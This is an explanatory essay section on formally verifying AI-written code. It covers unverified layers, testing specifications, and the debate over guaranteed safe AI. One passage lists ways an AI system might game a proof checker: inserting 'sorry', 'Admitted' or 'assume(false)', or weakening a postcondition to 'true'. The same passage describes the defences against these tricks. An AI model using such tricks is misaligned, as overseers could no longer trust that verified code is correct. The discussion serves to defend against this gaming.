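Time and memory requirements are easy to leave out of a formal specification. *P³* (2026), a paper on planning programs and proofs together, reports that agents sometimes met the specifications in VERINA and AlgoVeri with exponential-time algorithms. Breen and colleagues also found that verifiers and runtime tests measure different things, so a screen may need both.

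Preconditions and postconditions don't suit some changes. When Ma and colleagues extended their method to 266 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, 22 failed with every verifier. Most of these patches only renamed or moved code, and others changed internal data structures, side effects, or other things the specifications couldn't express.

### The machine, the libraries and the checker

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca and others (2017) examined three verified systems, including the original Chapar, and found 16 bugs, some of which could crash servers or return wrong results. Most were in the unverified code that connects a verified program to the network and operating system, and the rest were in the specifications and verification tools. They found none in the protocols that the proofs covered.

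These results support the use of proof but also show its limits. The proofs worked where they applied, and the faults were concentrated in a small part of the software. Fonseca and others built tests for that part that could detect 13 of the 16 bugs. Focusing tests there seems a good use of a limited budget.

In Ma and colleagues' benchmark, the axioms serve as that unverified layer. If a false axiom contradicts another axiom, the prover can prove any candidate correct. For example, if one axiom states that a library function returns 1 for the input 0 and another states that it returns 2, the prover can conclude that 1 equals 2, from which it can derive anything.

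Ma and colleagues therefore run each library function on random and hand-picked inputs and reject an axiom if any result contradicts it. To connect the verified model with the Python code that runs, they compare the two on at least 100,000 generated inputs. With Velvet and Lean, the comparison uses an AI-written Python translation of the model, which they call the weakest link in the guarantee. So even these proofs depend on finite test sets, although the tests check a few connections instead of the whole program.

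The checker has to be correct, and the developer has to use it properly. Lean accepts `sorry` in place of a missing proof, and Rocq accepts `Admitted`. These placeholders are useful while a proof is unfinished, but a screen must reject any candidate that contains one. Dafny and Verus programs can include `assume(false)`, which makes everything after it provable. An AI system might also replace the postcondition with `true`, which every program satisfies. Bursuc and colleagues block such tricks by keeping the specification outside the model's control and searching the generated code for known ways to bypass the checker.

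A proof assistant's core checker can be small enough for experts to study in detail, and many projects rely on the same one. A serious error is therefore less likely in the checker than in a new script written for a single screening, but it is still possible. A compiler or processor fault can also make a correct program behave incorrectly.

### Testing the specification

A developer who uses a specification to decide which programs are acceptable needs some way to tell whether the specification is right. In *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) screened AI-written specifications with examples. A good specification should accept correct input-output pairs (positive examples) and reject incorrect ones (negative examples). CODESPECBENCH tested executable conditions in a similar way, but the specifications in this study were logical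 statements in Rocq, which a computer can't always evaluate by running them.

Six models wrote specifications for the 164 programming exercises in HumanEval. Each specification went through four stages:

1. Rocq had to accept its syntax.
2. A language model had to prove that it accepted the first positive example.
3. The same model had to prove that it accepted all the positive examples, an average of 756 per exercise.
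4. The model looked at ten negative examples, which came from slightly altered versions of a correct program. If it thought that the specification accepted one, it tried to prove this. A successful proof eliminated the specification.

Gemini 3 Pro Preview did best, with 46 specifications (28.05%) passing every stage. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the lowest score, with two (1.22%).

Some of the 72% of Gemini's specifications that failed may have been correct, because a specification also fails if the model can't find a proof that it accepts a correct example. When Yang and colleagues tried the positive examples on specifications that experts had written and reviewed, the best prover completed the proofs for only 30.49% of the specifications. Gemini's specifications came close to that, so the score mostly reflects how difficult the proofs and Rocq's syntax are. The experiment used models from 2025 or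 earlier, and better provers would probably give higher scores.

Across the six models, 107 specifications passed all the positive examples, and the negative examples eliminated none of them. Yang and colleagues conclude that specifications that pass so many positive examples are usually precise enough to reject wrong outputs, at least for simple programs. But positive examples can't reveal that a specification accepts too much, because one that allowed every output would pass them all.

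The negative stage was also rather weak. A specification passed if the model wrongly judged that it rejected an example and so didn't attempt a proof, or if the model attempted a proof and failed to find one. Even with a perfect judge, ten examples would miss many faults. A specification that wrongly accepts one in twenty outputs from altered programs would have a 60% chance (0.95^10) of passing ten random ones. The chance that a faulty program passes random tests is calculated the same way.

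Checking a specification against a finite set of examples therefore has the same weaknesses as testing a program that way. Suppose a developer writes the extractor's specification as "the absolute path of every written file begins with the absolute path of the target directory". For the target `/tmp/extract`, it gives the right result on three sensible examples, accepting `/tmp/extract/subdir/normal.txt` and rejecting `/evil.txt` and `/tmp/evil-absolute.txt`. But this specification repeats the faulty 2016 check, so a prover could correctly show that the 2016 extractor satisfies it. Only a negative example such as `/tmp/extract-evil/evil.txt`, which the specification wrongly accepts, would expose the mistake.

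Testing the specification still has some advantages. The developer tests one specification instead of 10,000 programs, so they can put more thought into each example. A specification is often shorter than the programs it governs, and a person can read it. Known faulty programs also make good tests. Ma and colleagues require that the original buggy code fail to verify, and they make small changes to the correct program to check whether the specification rejects the altered versions. Their AI auditors also try to write a wrong program that still verifies.

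*Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (2026) counts a success only if the specification covers every stated requirement and the verifier accepts the program, so a model gets no credit for proving that its program meets a weaker specification. This safeguard depends on the list of requirements being complete.

### The debate over guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and others, 2024) proposes extending this kind of assurance from programs to AI systems that act in the world. In this approach, a world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be absolute or a limit on the probability of harm.

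The argument for this approach is that tests can show little about rare disasters. A developer can't run a billion hours of tests on every candidate, and a capable AI system may behave differently in situations that the tests don't include. The effort that proofs require used to be a strong argument against the approach, but that argument has weakened. On DafnyBench, the success rate rose from 68% to over 90% in about two years, and Agarwal and colleagues' system did in hours what had taken experts months.

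The usual objection is that many safety requirements can't yet be written as formulas. "Never write outside this directory" is easy to formalise, but "never help someone cause serious harm" would require definitions of help, harm and seriousness that nobody has yet stated precisely. Andrew Dickson adds in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof is about symbols, while models of the physical world are only approximate. For example, a proof about a self-driving car could be valid and the car could still hit a pedestrian whom its world model represents as a shadow.

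Supporters reply that a world model doesn't have to predict exactly what will happen. It can include a wide range of possibilities, and the proof must then cover all of them. This makes the guarantee more robust, but no useful system will pass if the range is too wide, and a range that is too narrow may leave out the real danger.

Partial specifications can also be valuable. A developer who can't define all harm may still be able to prove that a program never reads memory it shouldn't, or that a motor never runs while its guard is open. Such proofs rule out whole classes of fault and let people concentrate on the requirements that nobody can formalise, as long as nobody assumes the proofs cover those requirements too.

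A third reply is that AI systems could help to write the specifications. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that a model could question people in ordinary language until their intentions are clear, or work out the requirements from existing software. The second method could copy a fault in that software into the specification, as a developer would if they derived the extractor's rule from the 2016 version. The evidence so far is also discouraging. Claude Opus 4.8's specifications for real software problems failed the audit 44% of the time on average, although the model could usually satisfy a correct one.

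The objection is weaker for ordinary software than for AI systems acting in the open world. Many security and safety rules concern files, memory, permissions or device commands, which a program's code directly determines. Requiring each candidate to come with a proof that it follows such rules seems well worth the effort when a failure would be serious. Proving that an AI system will never harm anyone would require a world model and a definition of harm that don't exist, and making provers faster wouldn't change that.
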